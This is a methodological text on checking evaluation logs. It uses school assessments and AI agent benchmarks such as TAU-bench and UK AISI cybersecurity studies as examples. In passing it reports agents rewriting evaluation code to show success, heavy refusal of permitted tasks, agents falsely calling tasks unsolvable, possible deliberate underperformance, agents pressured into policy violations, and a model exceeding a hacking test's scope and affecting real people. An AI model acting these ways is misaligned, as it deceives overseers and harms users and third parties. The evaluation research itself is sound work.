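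A matching score is weak evidence that the log is complete if an empty log would often produce the same score. For example, when a booking is ineligible for a refund, an agent passes if it never requests one. If it requests none in 90 of 100 attempts, a program that reads an empty log will give the right score 90 times. It is therefore better to compare the underlying values as well, such as the number of refunds, their amounts and the bookings they belong to.

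The recomputation can also fail without an error message. Liu regraded saved attempts at the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The benchmark's software used the agent's name to decide how to set up the environment. It didn't recognize the name in four of the files, so it left out the customer's tools, and every replayed call to one of them returned "not found". The software printed a warning for each call but kept running, and it reported scores 59 to 82 percentage points too low. A recomputation should compare each tool result with the stored one and stop if too many differ.

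#### Running the log through a state machine

The kind of finite state machine used to extract process states can also test a log. The machine rejects any event for which it has no rule in its current state. The log passes if the machine accepts every event and ends in a final state. A rejection may mean that the log is faulty or that the analyst forgot a rule.

| What the machine finds in the refund log | Possible fault in the log | Possible fault in the machine |
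|---|---|---|
| A tool result without a call | The harness dropped the call | The scaffold loads some results automatically |
| A new model call while a refund request is still open | The harness dropped the tool result | The scaffold allows parallel work |
| The attempt ends while the agent is waiting for the payment service | The harness crashed | There is no rule for reaching the time limit |

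Someone has to look at a few rejected events in context to decide between the two. Adding a rule for every rejection would make the errors disappear without fixing anything.

The machine can't detect missing events if the remaining ones form a plausible sequence, as they may when both a refund request and its result are lost. Numbering the events exposes such a gap in the middle of an attempt. To expose missing events at the end, the harness also needs to store the total number of events outside the log.

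#### Rebuilding a session

To test whether a log can fully replay a pupil's session, a tester can record the screen during a trial session, rebuild the session from the log and watch the two side by side. For an agent, a program can rebuild the input to each model call from the stored messages and compare it, character by character, with the request the scaffold sent. During the pilot, the evaluator should set Inspect to keep every raw request, because by default it keeps only a few.

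To test progress completeness, the harness can take extra snapshots of the database at random moments, and an analyst can check whether applying the changes in the log produces the same contents as each snapshot.

Exact comparisons are realistic when the environment can't change. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026) builds agent tasks from archived telemetry and uses read-only tools. It reports that regenerating the task files from the archives produced byte-identical copies, and that all 89 reference solutions for the test tasks passed the scorer. These checks show that others can rebuild the benchmark, but not that an agent would repeat its behavior. Where live websites or simulated customers rule out an exact replay, a tester should compare the rebuilt session with records of the original run.

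### Running a pilot

#### Scripted runs

A pilot should begin with runs in which the tester enters prepared responses to every item and checks that the same responses appear in the final data file. *8.4 Testing CBA Projects*, part of the CBA ItemBuilder documentation, calls these "mock cases". They should include skipped questions, timeouts and tests abandoned early, because these often need special codes. A screen recording helps show whether a mismatch came from the software or from the tester clicking the wrong button.

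For an agent evaluation, the tester can replace the language model with a short script that makes a fixed series of tool calls. One script might check the customer's identity, refund $240 and send a confirmation. Another might issue the refund without checking identity, and a third might request a refund on an ineligible booking and get an error. Before running each script, the tester writes down the events and score they expect from it.

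Scripts that make deliberate mistakes are as important as correct ones. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audits Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. One check in the audit rebuilds a task and runs a known correct solution, which reveals when a change in an outside website or software package has broken the task. But in one task, a faulty environment had left the grader without a correct answer to compare against, and the grader accepted wrong outputs. After the repair, the pass rate on that task fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. A script that submits a wrong answer directly tests for this kind of fault.

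#### Deliberate faults

Next, the tester causes the failures that the log will have to survive. For the refund agent, these might include:

- making the payment service time out after it has processed the payment
- stopping the harness in the middle of a tool call
- returning a tool result of 10,000 lines
- letting two helpers act at the same time
- preventing the grader from reaching the database

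In a school test, the tester might disconnect a tablet for five minutes or restart it during a question. Each time, the log should contain every event up to the fault and enough information to identify what went wrong.

The tester can also check the tests by deleting 50 random events from a copy of the log. If the tests detect only 40 of the deletions, the other ten show which losses would go undetected.

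#### Dry run of the analysis

The third step is to run the planned analysis on the pilot data, from the raw files to the final tables. *8.6 Data Processing after Assessments*, also from the CBA ItemBuilder documentation, recommends writing the data preparation scripts before the assessment begins and testing them on made-up data. If the evaluator plans to report how often the agent checked identities under pressure, the dry run should produce that number. An empty column usually means the log is missing a field, which programmers can still add at this stage.

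The scripts should read the raw files without changing them. If the evaluator finds a mistake in the preparation, they can redo the whole analysis from the original data.

#### Repair and repeat

After each repair, the tester should repeat all the scripted runs, because a change that fixes one event can break another. Once the scripts produce the expected logs, the evaluator can run a small pilot with real pupils or the actual model, whose behavior will include things nobody scripted.

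Open Game Data's *Event Logging Setup* makes testing the logging code a separate step and estimates that it will take one or two working days for a game. Testing will probably take longer for an agent evaluation with a payment service, a simulated customer and a grader.

### Tracing seven disagreements in 200 runs

In this invented pilot, an evaluator runs the refund agent 200 times, half of them with eligible bookings. For eligible bookings, the grader checks the database for one refund of the right amount. For ineligible bookings, it checks the log for refund requests, because the database doesn't record rejected requests. An analyst then recomputes all the scores from the log alone.

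| | Recomputed pass | Recomputed fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored pass** | 141 | 5 |
| **Stored fail** | 2 | 52 |

The scores agree in 193 of 200 runs (96.5%). The other seven are few enough to examine one at a time.

The analyst starts with the five runs that have a stored pass but a recomputed fail. All five involve eligible bookings. The database contains the correct refund each time, but the log contains no refund, so the log is incomplete. The five runs used the same software as the others and took place on different days.

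According to the times in the database, all five attempts ended less than two seconds after the refund. Four other attempts ended just as quickly after a refund, but their logs are complete. The programmers tell the analyst that the recorder sends events in batches, one every two seconds. When an attempt ended, the harness shut the recorder down without waiting for the last batch. For the four complete logs, a batch happened to go out between the refund and the end of the attempt.

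To confirm this, a tester writes a script that pays a refund and ends the attempt a tenth of a second later. The refund is missing from the log in 19 of 20 runs. The programmers make the harness wait for the last batch, and nothing is missing from the next 20 runs. Checking for gaps in the event numbers would not have exposed this fault, because the missing events were always the last ones.

In the two runs with a stored fail and a recomputed pass, the log and the database both contain one correct refund, so the stored score must be wrong. The harness's error messages show that the grader couldn't connect to the database and that the harness then stored a zero. The harness should have given these runs the status "ungraded".

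Some of the 193 matching scores are also wrong. For ineligible bookings, the grader and the analyst both relied on the log, so both would have passed a run if its refund request was missing from the log. The analyst then checks the payment service's own records and finds three rejected requests that the log lacks, which means those three runs should have failed.

The correct number of passes is 145, or 72.5%. The stored scores gave 73% and the recomputed scores 71.5%, so comparing only the averages would probably have revealed no problem, even though ten runs had a faulty log or score. The fault could have caused a larger error in a comparison between an agent that always sends a closing message and one that doesn't, because it affected attempts that ended right after a refund request.

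### Common faults in raw logs

Analysts often have to work with logs that nobody tested this way. In *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments*, Hwangbo, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the faults they found in logs from PIAAC's problem-solving items and how they handled them. Their data come from the American sample, with about 1,340 respondents for each of 14 items.

Some events appear in the wrong order. Sorting them by time within each person and item usually fixes this, but not if the program restarted, because a restart sets the clock back to zero. A simple sort would then move everything after the restart to the beginning.

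Hwangbo and colleagues estimate the time of the restart and add that time to the events that follow. Suppose the last event before the restart came at 80 seconds, and the first event after it came at 6 seconds on the new clock. They add half of the 6 seconds to the 80, which puts the restart at 83 seconds and moves the next event from 6 to 89 seconds. This restores the order of events and preserves the intervals on each side of the restart, but nobody knows how long the restart took. An analyst who studies pauses should exclude the interval that contains the restart.

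A log may also contain duplicates, where two entries for the same person and item have the same event type and time. These inflate any count of actions. Removing exact duplicates is usually right, but a respondent who types "ll" may produce two identical entries from two real keystrokes. Whether to keep those entries depends on the purpose of the analysis, and the analyst should document the choice.

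The most complicated problem is that one action can produce several entries. In one item, respondents sort emails into folders. An example log has four entries for moving the first email: the start of the drag at 32,467 milliseconds, a view of the folder at 35,562, and both a "drop" and a "move" at 35,606. An analyst who counted rows would find four actions instead of one.

Hwangbo and colleagues offer two remedies. An analyst can group all the entries that follow a main entry within a short time, which is easy but depends on an arbitrary limit. With a limit of 100 milliseconds, the drag in this example would remain separate from the drop. Alternatively, the analyst can find the combinations that recur in the log and replace each with one action, which takes longer but is more precise. The PIAAC items use three kinds of interface (email, spreadsheet and web), so the analyst can work out the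 patterns for one item of each kind and reuse them.

The log also includes entries that the respondent didn't cause, such as the one marking the start of an item. If an analyst counts that entry as an action, every respondent's time to first action becomes zero.

Language models can write the code for this cleaning, but somebody has to test it. Hwangbo and colleagues gave five models the same detailed instructions, had each write one program in Python and one in R, and compared the output with that of their own hand-written code. Seven of the ten programs matched the hand-written code's output on more than 99% of the values. Both programs from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite matched on about 88%, because of small differences in the times, and both from Qwen 3.5 needed manual corrections. The timing differences have little effect on most analyses, though they could matter in a study of pauses between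 keystrokes. The comparison can't detect a bad cleaning rule, because a program that follows the rule will match the hand-written code.

Cleaning can also hide a fault, for example if a program deletes thousands of duplicates that a broken recorder is producing. It makes sense to count the entries that each cleaning step removes or changes, and to investigate if one version of the software or one group of respondents accounts for most of them.

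### When whole runs are missing

Crashes and timeouts can remove entire attempts from the data. If the losses were random, they would only make the results less precise, but long and difficult attempts usually have more opportunities to crash. For example, an agent might attempt 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, and 40 of the hard attempts might crash before the harness saves a result.

| | Easy | Hard | All |
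|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Passes if nothing had crashed | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Attempts with a saved result | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Passes among the saved results | 45 | 3 | 48 |

The agent would have passed 60% of the tasks without crashes. Its pass rate is 80% (48 of 60) if the evaluator ignores the missing attempts and 48% (48 of 100) if the evaluator counts them as failures. Ignoring them would rank this agent above a better one with a true pass rate of 70% and no crashes.

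From the data alone, the evaluator can conclude only that the pass rate is between 48% and 88%, depending on how many of the 40 missing attempts would have passed. The evaluator can narrow this range by calculating separate rates for easy and hard tasks. The agent passed 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the recorded hard ones, which averages to 60%. But this estimate is right only if the missing hard attempts resembled the recorded ones, and ten recorded attempts are very few to rely on.

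Losses on this scale are not unusual. Before analyzing why agents failed, Buchanan and colleagues removed the roughly 27% of runs that were infrastructure failures. In Wiedmann and colleagues' scientific tasks, 19.3% of runs used up their budget without producing a score. On most of the tasks, some combinations of model and scaffold finished every run and others finished none, so averaging only the finished runs would compare very different selections of runs. Readers often can't check for this. Liu cites *Rollout Cards* (2026), which audited 50 code repositories for agent research and found that none reported its failed or skipped runs.

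#### Deciding what counts as a failure

Evaluators disagree about how to treat these runs. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on biological data, counts every crash as a failure so that a model can't benefit from crashing. This is fair if the agent caused the crash, for instance by using up the computer's memory, but not if the model's provider had an outage.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents make programs run faster, scores wrong outputs, timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures, but continues or replaces runs that the infrastructure interrupted. For eight agents with three runs each on 32 tasks, it reports 768 scored runs and lists the unscored ones by cause, including 215 that failed because the model's service didn't respond properly and 108 that the infrastructure cancelled. It chooses runs by when they finished and whether they were valid,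 regardless of their scores.

*Async-RBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that handle tasks running in the background, has similar rules. Its evaluators repeat an interrupted attempt with the same task, model and settings, and they never pick the best of several valid attempts. They don't replace missing scores with zeros. If any scores remain missing, they report how many tasks and runs the average includes.

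Repeating runs seems the best of these approaches, but it can bias the results. Suppose the hotel's test system crashes whenever an agent requests two refunds at once. If the evaluator blames the infrastructure and repeats the run until it finishes, the final data will contain only runs in which the agent didn't make that mistake. The evaluator should therefore keep the logs of the interrupted runs and check what the agent was doing just before each crash.

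After a timeout, unlike a crash, the environment usually survives and the grader can still inspect it. Buchanan and colleagues report that 11.8% of the graded timeouts on Terminal-Bench passed, presumably because the agent had finished the work but was still checking it or hadn't stopped. Automatically scoring timeouts as zero would have turned those passes into failures. Excluding timeouts would also be misleading, because they accounted for 68% of the failures with the Claude Code scaffold but only 18% with Gemini CLI.

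To count missing runs, the evaluator needs a list of planned attempts that doesn't depend on their logs. The harness can write this list before the first run, then mark each attempt as graded, ungraded, timed out or crashed. Dubois and colleagues checked that every combination of evaluation and model had the same number of attempts, which catches uneven losses but not a crash that removes the same number of attempts from each. With the list, an evaluator could report the invented example as "100 planned, 60 graded, 40 crashed, all on hard tasks", and readers would know not to trust the 80%.

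## Using the log to support or challenge a score's meaning

A complete log can still leave the meaning of a score unclear. If a respondent spends three seconds on an item and moves on, the log may record this accurately, but an analyst still has to decide whether the respondent guessed, gave up or saw at once that they couldn't do it. An indicator computed from a log is itself a kind of score, so it needs its own validity argument before anyone uses it to support or challenge another score.

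### Checking that an indicator measures what its name suggests

Researchers can check an indicator by correlation or by experiment. For a correlational check, they use a theory to predict which other measures the indicator should and shouldn't correlate with, then test those predictions. The other measures might be test scores, eye movements, or what people say while thinking aloud. Researchers can also check whether experts and novices differ on the indicator as expected.

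Researchers can test an interpretation experimentally by changing something that should change the indicator. In PIAAC's Job Search item, total time on relevant pages is meant to show how people allocate their attention. A researcher could hide the registration requirement in a long paragraph, or put it two clicks away instead of one. If people spent no more time on the relevant pages, that would be evidence against the interpretation.

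#### Rapid responses in PIAAC

*Test-taking engagement in PIAAC* compared four ways of using response times to identify people who weren't trying. Two used fixed cut-offs of three and five seconds. The other two set a cut-off for each item, using either the humps in the distribution of response times or the correctness of the answers, as described earlier. The correctness method counted any response faster than the quickest correct answer as disengaged, which put the cut-off for one item at six seconds.

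If the indicator works, engaged responses should be correct far more often than chance, and disengaged ones no more often than chance. With the correctness method, 56% of engaged responses were correct in literacy, 63% in numeracy and 43% in problem solving. No disengaged responses were correct, but the method guarantees that result, so it isn't evidence that the indicator works.

A second prediction was that higher ability should improve performance only when people are engaged. For one literacy item examined in detail, the five-second cut-off failed this test, evidently because it counted some genuine attempts as disengaged. The correctness method performed slightly better overall, although part of its advantage comes from how it is defined.

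Disengagement was rare, accounting for well under 5% of literacy responses in most countries, under 1% of numeracy responses in almost all, and usually between 5% and 10% of problem-solving responses. It was more common in the second half of the test, which is consistent with people getting tired.

The indicator is less clear as evidence of motivation. OECD's *Measuring disengagement in the Survey of Adult Skills* concludes that disengagement strongly reduces the chance of a correct answer. But a low chance of success may also cause disengagement. Among 20,923 Canadian respondents, disengagement increased with item difficulty. In numeracy and problem solving, it increased less for people who had done well on a short pre-test. These results suggest that people give up quickly on items they expect to fail.

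PIAAC counted a blank response as "not attempted" if the respondent left the item within five seconds, and as wrong if they took longer. If weak respondents leave quickly because they can see that an item is too hard for them, treating it as not attempted makes them look more able than they are.

#### Checking who wrote a document

Hahnel, Kroehne and colleagues (2019), in *Validating process variables of sourcing in an assessment of multiple document comprehension*, studied whether readers look up who wrote a text and what kind of document it is. They gave 310 German university students sets of two or three documents on a topic, with questions that required comparing them. Students had to press a button to see a document's source, so the log recorded each time they did. Hahnel and colleagues defined three indicators and made separate predictions for each.

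| Indicator | Evidence rule | Share of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | Opened the source within the first 10% of the time on the document | 34% | Higher for students with better comprehension and better school grades, as predicted |
| Repeated | Opened the source more than once | 34% | Higher with better comprehension, more documents and more contradictions, as predicted, but not with more questions about sources |
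| Task-related | Went from a question to a document and, within 10 seconds, to its source | 21% | Higher with better comprehension, but not with more questions about sources |

The failed prediction in the last row is serious because questions about sources should prompt this behavior. Hahnel and colleagues advise against interpreting the task-related indicator until it has a better definition. They suspect that 10 seconds is too long.

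The evidence for repeated sourcing is better but imprecise. The odds of reopening a source were about 4.8 times as high with three documents as with two, with a 95% range from about 1.5 to 15 (the coefficient was 1.56 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.59). The test had only six sets of documents, and only two of those sets contained two documents, so other differences between the sets could matter too.

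The link with comprehension is also partly built into the test, because some comprehension questions required students to open the sources. Students opened sources more often later in the session, which nobody had predicted. The odds of proactive sourcing were about five times as high for the third set of documents as for the first. A researcher comparing individual students would have to allow for the order in which they saw the sets.

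A simpler indicator, whether a student opened the source at all, had the highest reliability of the four, but it couldn't separate a student who checks every author first from one who goes back to resolve a contradiction.

#### Experiments with agents

Experiments are easier with AI agents because an evaluator can rerun the same task with one sentence changed. Suppose the hotel company measures its refund agent's care by counting how often the agent looks up the policy. The count should rise when the evaluator removes the policy from the agent's instructions, and when a booking has an unusual rate. If it rises as much when the evaluator only rewords the lookup tool's description, the company is measuring the effect of that wording rather than care.

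### From an agent's score to a decision to use it

A company that chooses an agent by its benchmark score infers from the score what the agent can do, from that how useful it will be in practice, and from that whether it is safe to deploy. Kirgis and colleagues set out these three inferences and collected examples of how each can fail.

| Inference | Documented threat |
|---|---|
| Score to capability (score too high) | Agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success |
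| Score to capability (score too low) | A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% |
| Capability to real-world use | Maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing solutions on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software |
| Capability to safe deployment | Web agents violated the written policy in nearly 40% of the tasks they completed successfully |

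Which inference a problem undermines depends on the claim being made. In cybersecurity tests, each doubling of the token budget improved performance by about the same amount, up to 50 million tokens. Limiting a test to 2.5 million tokens therefore undermines the claim that a model can't carry out an attack. It doesn't undermine the narrower claim that the model fails with 2.5 million tokens, though that result may reveal little about what an attacker with a larger budget could do.

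Safety also needs its own measure. Singapore's AI safety institute (Singapore AISI, 2026) points out that an agent may look safe because it failed the task and so never leaked anything. If the refund agent reveals another customer's details in 6 of 100 attempts, but 40 attempts crashed before opening any customer's record, the more informative rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. An evaluator can calculate this only if the log shows how far each attempt got.

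Some people object that only outcomes matter, and for some claims they are right. A test of hacking ability, for example, should probably count a break-in through a weakness the test's designers didn't plan. But a benchmark is supposed to predict what the agent will do elsewhere, where an unexpected route to success may not exist. An agent that fixes a bug by copying the fix from the project's version history can't do that when the bug is new.

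The objection is even weaker for safety, because the steps an agent takes can themselves be harmful. Kirgis and colleagues compare two coding agents that both score zero, one that fails because of a small syntax error and one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the project.

### The TAU-bench Airline study

Kirgis and colleagues applied this approach to TAU-bench Airline, using results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all with the same simple scaffold. They measured pass^5, the probability that an agent passes a task in all five attempts. This is much stricter than an ordinary pass rate. An agent with an independent 80% chance of passing each attempt has a pass^5 of 0.8^5, or 33%.

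They started with tasks that almost no agent passed (under 5%) and tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively often. Two language models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the instructions, logs and reference answers and judged whether the benchmark had caused a failure. People checked every task afterwards and found faults in 25 of the 50, the ones described earlier.

When Kirgis and colleagues excluded the faulty tasks, average pass^5 across the 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. If 20.8% covers all 50 tasks, the average for the excluded ones was

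(50 × 20.8% − 25 × 40.0%) ÷ 25 = 1.6%.

The agents had therefore almost never passed an excluded task five times out of five, and the other 25 tasks accounted for about 96% of the total.

#### What the doubling shows

The evidence that the removed tasks were faulty comes from the review of each task, which found, for example, reference answers that required the agent to cancel a booking against the airline's own policy. The doubling of the average score is not evidence of faults, because removing the half of a test on which scores are close to zero roughly doubles the average whether those tasks are faulty or just very hard.

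Kirgis and colleagues describe the original scores as understating the agents' capability by about half. This assumes that the agents would do as well on repaired versions of the faulty tasks as on the sound ones, which is unknown because they did not run the repaired tasks in this study. Average pass^5 over the 50 tasks could be anywhere from 20%, if the agents failed every repaired task, to 70%, if they passed them all. The study does establish that the published 20.8% is a poor measure of ability, because for half the tasks it mostly reflects the benchmark's mistakes.

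The two models also examined only failed runs, so they couldn't detect a task that passes bad work. Some of the remaining 25 tasks may be too lenient, in which case 40.0% would overstate performance on those 25.

Researchers at Amazon separately reviewed the tasks by hand and flagged 24 as faulty. The two teams agreed that 20 tasks were faulty and 21 were sound, but disagreed about the other nine. Most of the faults that either team found seem real, but the exact corrected score depends on who did the review.

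Building better benchmarks reduces the need to check logs but doesn't remove it. The people who repaired this benchmark first had to learn what was wrong with it, and they learned much of this from the logs. In *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, CAISI, a US government center for AI standards, describes using log-reading tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues add that designers can't foresee every shortcut, especially on longer tasks. This seems right, since each new model can find shortcuts that earlier ones missed.

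#### Agents that give in to persuasion

The second part of the study examined whether a good score means an agent is ready for real customers, who will push for exceptions. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press the agent to break the policy. A language model searched the logs for attempts in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

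Under the rubric, a case counted only if a clear policy forbade what the customer wanted, the customer pushed for it, and the agent then did it or promised to. A mistaken cancellation that nobody had pushed for did not count.

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to be talked into a violation. A table of pass^5 scores would not show this difference. A failed attempt can mean that the agent refused a legitimate request or that it gave money away, which are very different problems for an airline.

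The evidence is too weak to support Kirgis and colleagues' conclusion that some models rated as capable would probably "degrade catastrophically" with adversarial users. Thirteen tasks with simulated customers can show that two models differ, but not how often real customers would succeed in pressuring a model into a violation. The comparison also lacks a control. Under the rubric, the order of events determines whether a violation is attributed to pressure, but an agent that misunderstands the policy might have granted the same refund to a polite customer on the second request. Running the 13 tasks again with customers who accept the first answer would distinguish between these two explanations.

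### What 6,390 transcripts added to the pass rates

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* fully describes the cybersecurity study mentioned earlier, which checked pass rates against the logs. Nine models from two developers (A1 to A4 and B1 to B5) attempted each of 71 tasks ten times. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks and noted anything that looked like a fault. They then collected statistics across the whole set, such as transcript length and tool use. Finally, they searched for particular statements by keyword and with a language model.

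A simple count exposed the worst problem. About 30% of B4's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were a version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually typed this into the tool for submitting answers, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

The figures given earlier come from the institute's shorter summary, which attributes the 10% refusal rate and the 30% rate of policy warnings to two different agents. The full study attributes both to B5, and the more serious finding is B4's refusal rate of about 30%.

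How much the refusals distort the score depends on how they were spread across tasks. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded in any of its ten attempts. If B4 refused three of the ten attempts at every task, it still had seven chances at each. But if it refused all ten attempts at 30% of the tasks, it never tried those tasks, and we can't tell from the score whether it could have solved them.

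Whether to count refusals as failures depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Refusals are real results about how the model treats ordinary users, but they hide how much it could help an attacker, who may find a way around them.

The other checks found quieter problems:

- B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the instructions told them to use one every time. The software then had to prompt them to continue.
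- A1, B2 and B3 wrote increasingly long messages as the attempts went on, and tended to stop using tools when they did. One model ended by thanking the user and saying goodbye.
- A3 and A4 produced very little reasoning, although the evaluators had set reasoning to "high".

The last finding would change how an evaluator reports the result, because "A4 with high reasoning effort" would mislead readers about what the model did, even though it accurately describes the settings.

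UK AISI acknowledges that its language model read only a subset of the transcripts, one message at a time, and that the researchers spot-checked the labels without measuring their error rate. One set of checks, on ten failed attempts by each model, cost about £300. The study also doesn't show that any model would have solved more tasks without these problems. To find out, the institute would have to fix the prompts and run the tasks again.

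### Labeling logs with a language model

Nobody can read 6,390 long transcripts closely, so evaluators increasingly use a language model to label them. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* sets out a procedure for doing this well:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Prepare a database of logs.
3. Explore the logs, partly by reading them.
4. Turn the general question into specific signals.
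5. Develop a *scanner*, an automatic method for finding those signals.
6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for instance to rerun attempts or test a hypothesis.

For the third step, Dubois and colleagues recommend choosing some transcripts deliberately. An attempt that succeeded suspiciously fast may involve a shortcut, and one that stopped near a limit may indicate a faulty tool. Transcripts from a model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones are also worth reading.

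In one cybersecurity evaluation, keyword searches missed many refusals, so the researchers had a language model sort whole transcripts into four classes: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. At first, this model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript. The researchers suggest clearer instructions, with marked boundaries around the transcript, to prevent this.

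They also advise asking the scanner to give an explanation before the label and to cite the supporting passage, because scanners sometimes report content that isn't in the log. When evaluators change the scanner's model, they have to validate the scanner again.

On 400 transcripts, the scanner's choice among four classes matched a researcher's 99.0% of the time. The paper names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the scanner, so it isn't clear which model produced this result. The review also found agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, and Dubois and colleagues widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this behavior. This was sensible, but the transcripts they used to change the definition could no longer serve as an independent test of it. Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of human labels for the final check.

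#### Whether model judges repeat the problem

Critics object that if a language model's score needs checking, so do the labels from the language model that checks it, and so on without end. The TAU-bench study shows that this worry is justified. The table compares GPT-5's verdicts on the 50 tasks with the human verdicts.

| | Faulty (human review) | Sound (human review) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
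| **GPT-5 says faulty** | 23 | 12 | 35 |
| **GPT-5 says sound** | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| **Total** | 25 | 25 | 50 |

GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks, a *recall* of 92%. But it also flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, a *false-alarm rate* of 48%, and an evaluator who trusted it would have thrown those tasks out. Only 23 of its 35 flags were correct, a *precision* of 66%.

Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behavior in a finished transcript is much easier than completing the task, and cheaper than running more attempts. The near-perfect results for refusals support them, but the results for faulty tasks show that the difficulty depends on what the judge is looking for. A refusal is usually visible in the text, whereas recognizing a faulty task requires comparing a policy, a database and a reference answer. Checking the judges ultimately depends on people labeling a sample,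 though people disagree too, as the two manual reviews did.

How accurate the judge has to be also depends on its purpose. If an evaluator wants to find every case in which an agent deleted a database, missed cases are more serious than false alarms, which a person can quickly dismiss. Both kinds of error matter when the evaluator wants to report a rate.

#### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

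Once a judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can correct the rate it reports. Let *p* be the true rate of a behavior, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share *r* of the true cases and a share *f* of the rest, so

observed rate = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (observed rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*).

GPT-5 flagged 35 of 50 tasks, or 70%. The corrected rate is (0.70 − 0.48) ÷ (0.92 − 0.48) = 0.50, which necessarily matches the human count because the error rates come from the same 50 tasks. The formula becomes useful when the judge is applied to logs that nobody has checked.

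In this invented example, a judge reads the logs of two refund agents and flags attempts in which the agent gave in to the customer. It flags 8% of each agent's attempts.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 8% | 8% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 2% |
| Corrected rate | 3.5% | 6.8% |

Agent B gives in about twice as often as Agent A, although their observed rates are identical. The judge sometimes mistakes Agent A's long apologies and offers to pass on complaints for giving in. An evaluator who had measured the judge's errors only on the two agents' combined logs would have applied the same correction to both and missed the difference.

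The correction depends on accurate error rates. Suppose GPT-5 flagged 60 of 100 tasks in another benchmark as faulty. With a false-alarm rate of 48%, the corrected share of faulty tasks is 27%. But the false-alarm rate is an estimate from 25 sound tasks, and the true rate could easily be 40% or 55%, which would make the corrected share 38% or 14%. The new benchmark may also have different kinds of faults, which GPT-5 may detect more or less reliably.

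It is safer to have people check a random sample of the judge's labels on the new logs themselves. If the judge flags 80 of 1,000 attempts, a person might read 50 of the flagged attempts and find that 20 (40%) are real. The person might also read 200 of the unflagged ones and find one real case (0.5%). The estimated rate is

0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × 0.5% = 3.7%.

This method doesn't assume that the judge performs as it did on older data. Its weak point is the unflagged sample, because finding a single case in 200 gives a very uncertain estimate. Neither method corrects individual labels, so a corrected average can't show whether a particular attempt was a violation.

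#### Relating the labels to the scores

The next step is to check whether a behavior affects the score. Suppose an agent passes 120 of 200 attempts and takes a forbidden shortcut in 20. If 18 of those 20 attempts failed, the shortcuts can account for at most two passes. Counting those two as failures would lower the pass rate only from 60% to 59%, though the shortcuts may still matter a great deal for safety.

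Kirgis and colleagues also suggest comparing the chance of success with and without a behavior. If the refund agent passes 45 of the 60 attempts in which it reads the policy and 30 of the 60 in which it doesn't, the ratio is 75% ÷ 50%, or 1.5. This ratio doesn't show that reading the policy causes success, because the agent may read it mainly for simple bookings, which it would have handled correctly anyway. Comparing attempts at the same task reduces this problem, but only an experiment, such as requiring the agent to read the policy in a random half of the attempts, can show the effect.

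### What a log cannot establish

The same logged behavior can have several causes. One of the cybersecurity agents wrote that "all feasible steps have been thoroughly explored" and stopped. It may have been unable to go further or been trained to end long conversations politely. It might even have been holding back. The transcript is compatible with all three explanations.

A model's written reasoning can help show what it intended, and UK AISI found such reasoning useful for spotting unsafe behavior that did no harm. But the reasoning can omit the real reasons for the behavior, so a claim about intention needs more evidence than the log. The evaluator can change one thing at a time, such as a promised reward or a hint that nobody is watching, and see whether the behavior changes. Even then, the evaluator is inferring intention from a pattern of behavior.

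Logs are also weak evidence that something never happens. If an evaluator finds no violations in *n* independent attempts, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 400 attempts, that is 0.75%, which would mean 7,500 violations in a million customer conversations. If the judge finds only 90% of violations, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (400 × 0.9), or 0.83%.

This calculation assumes that real customers resemble the simulated ones, and it covers only behavior that the log would have recorded. If the harness didn't record outgoing emails, the judge would have missed any violations in them.

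## Keeping, protecting and sharing logs

Outsiders can test a validity argument only if the records behind it survive and are available to them. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. Because the transcripts survived, Anthropic could examine those nine runs itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside an independent report, so readers can compare two accounts of the same events.

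### How long to keep which records

Problems can take months to emerge. Anthropic's security incident of January 2026 surfaced only in August, so deleting transcripts after 90 days would have erased the evidence. In the wider search that followed, Anthropic also used records from outside its security tests, including logs of training environments and sub-agents.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about the incident. A company that deletes its logs early is less likely to find out, which is a good reason to set a minimum retention period in advance.

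Keeping all logs forever would be expensive and would prolong the risk to anyone whose data they contain. The retention periods below are suggestions, and the law or a promise to test-takers may require shorter ones.

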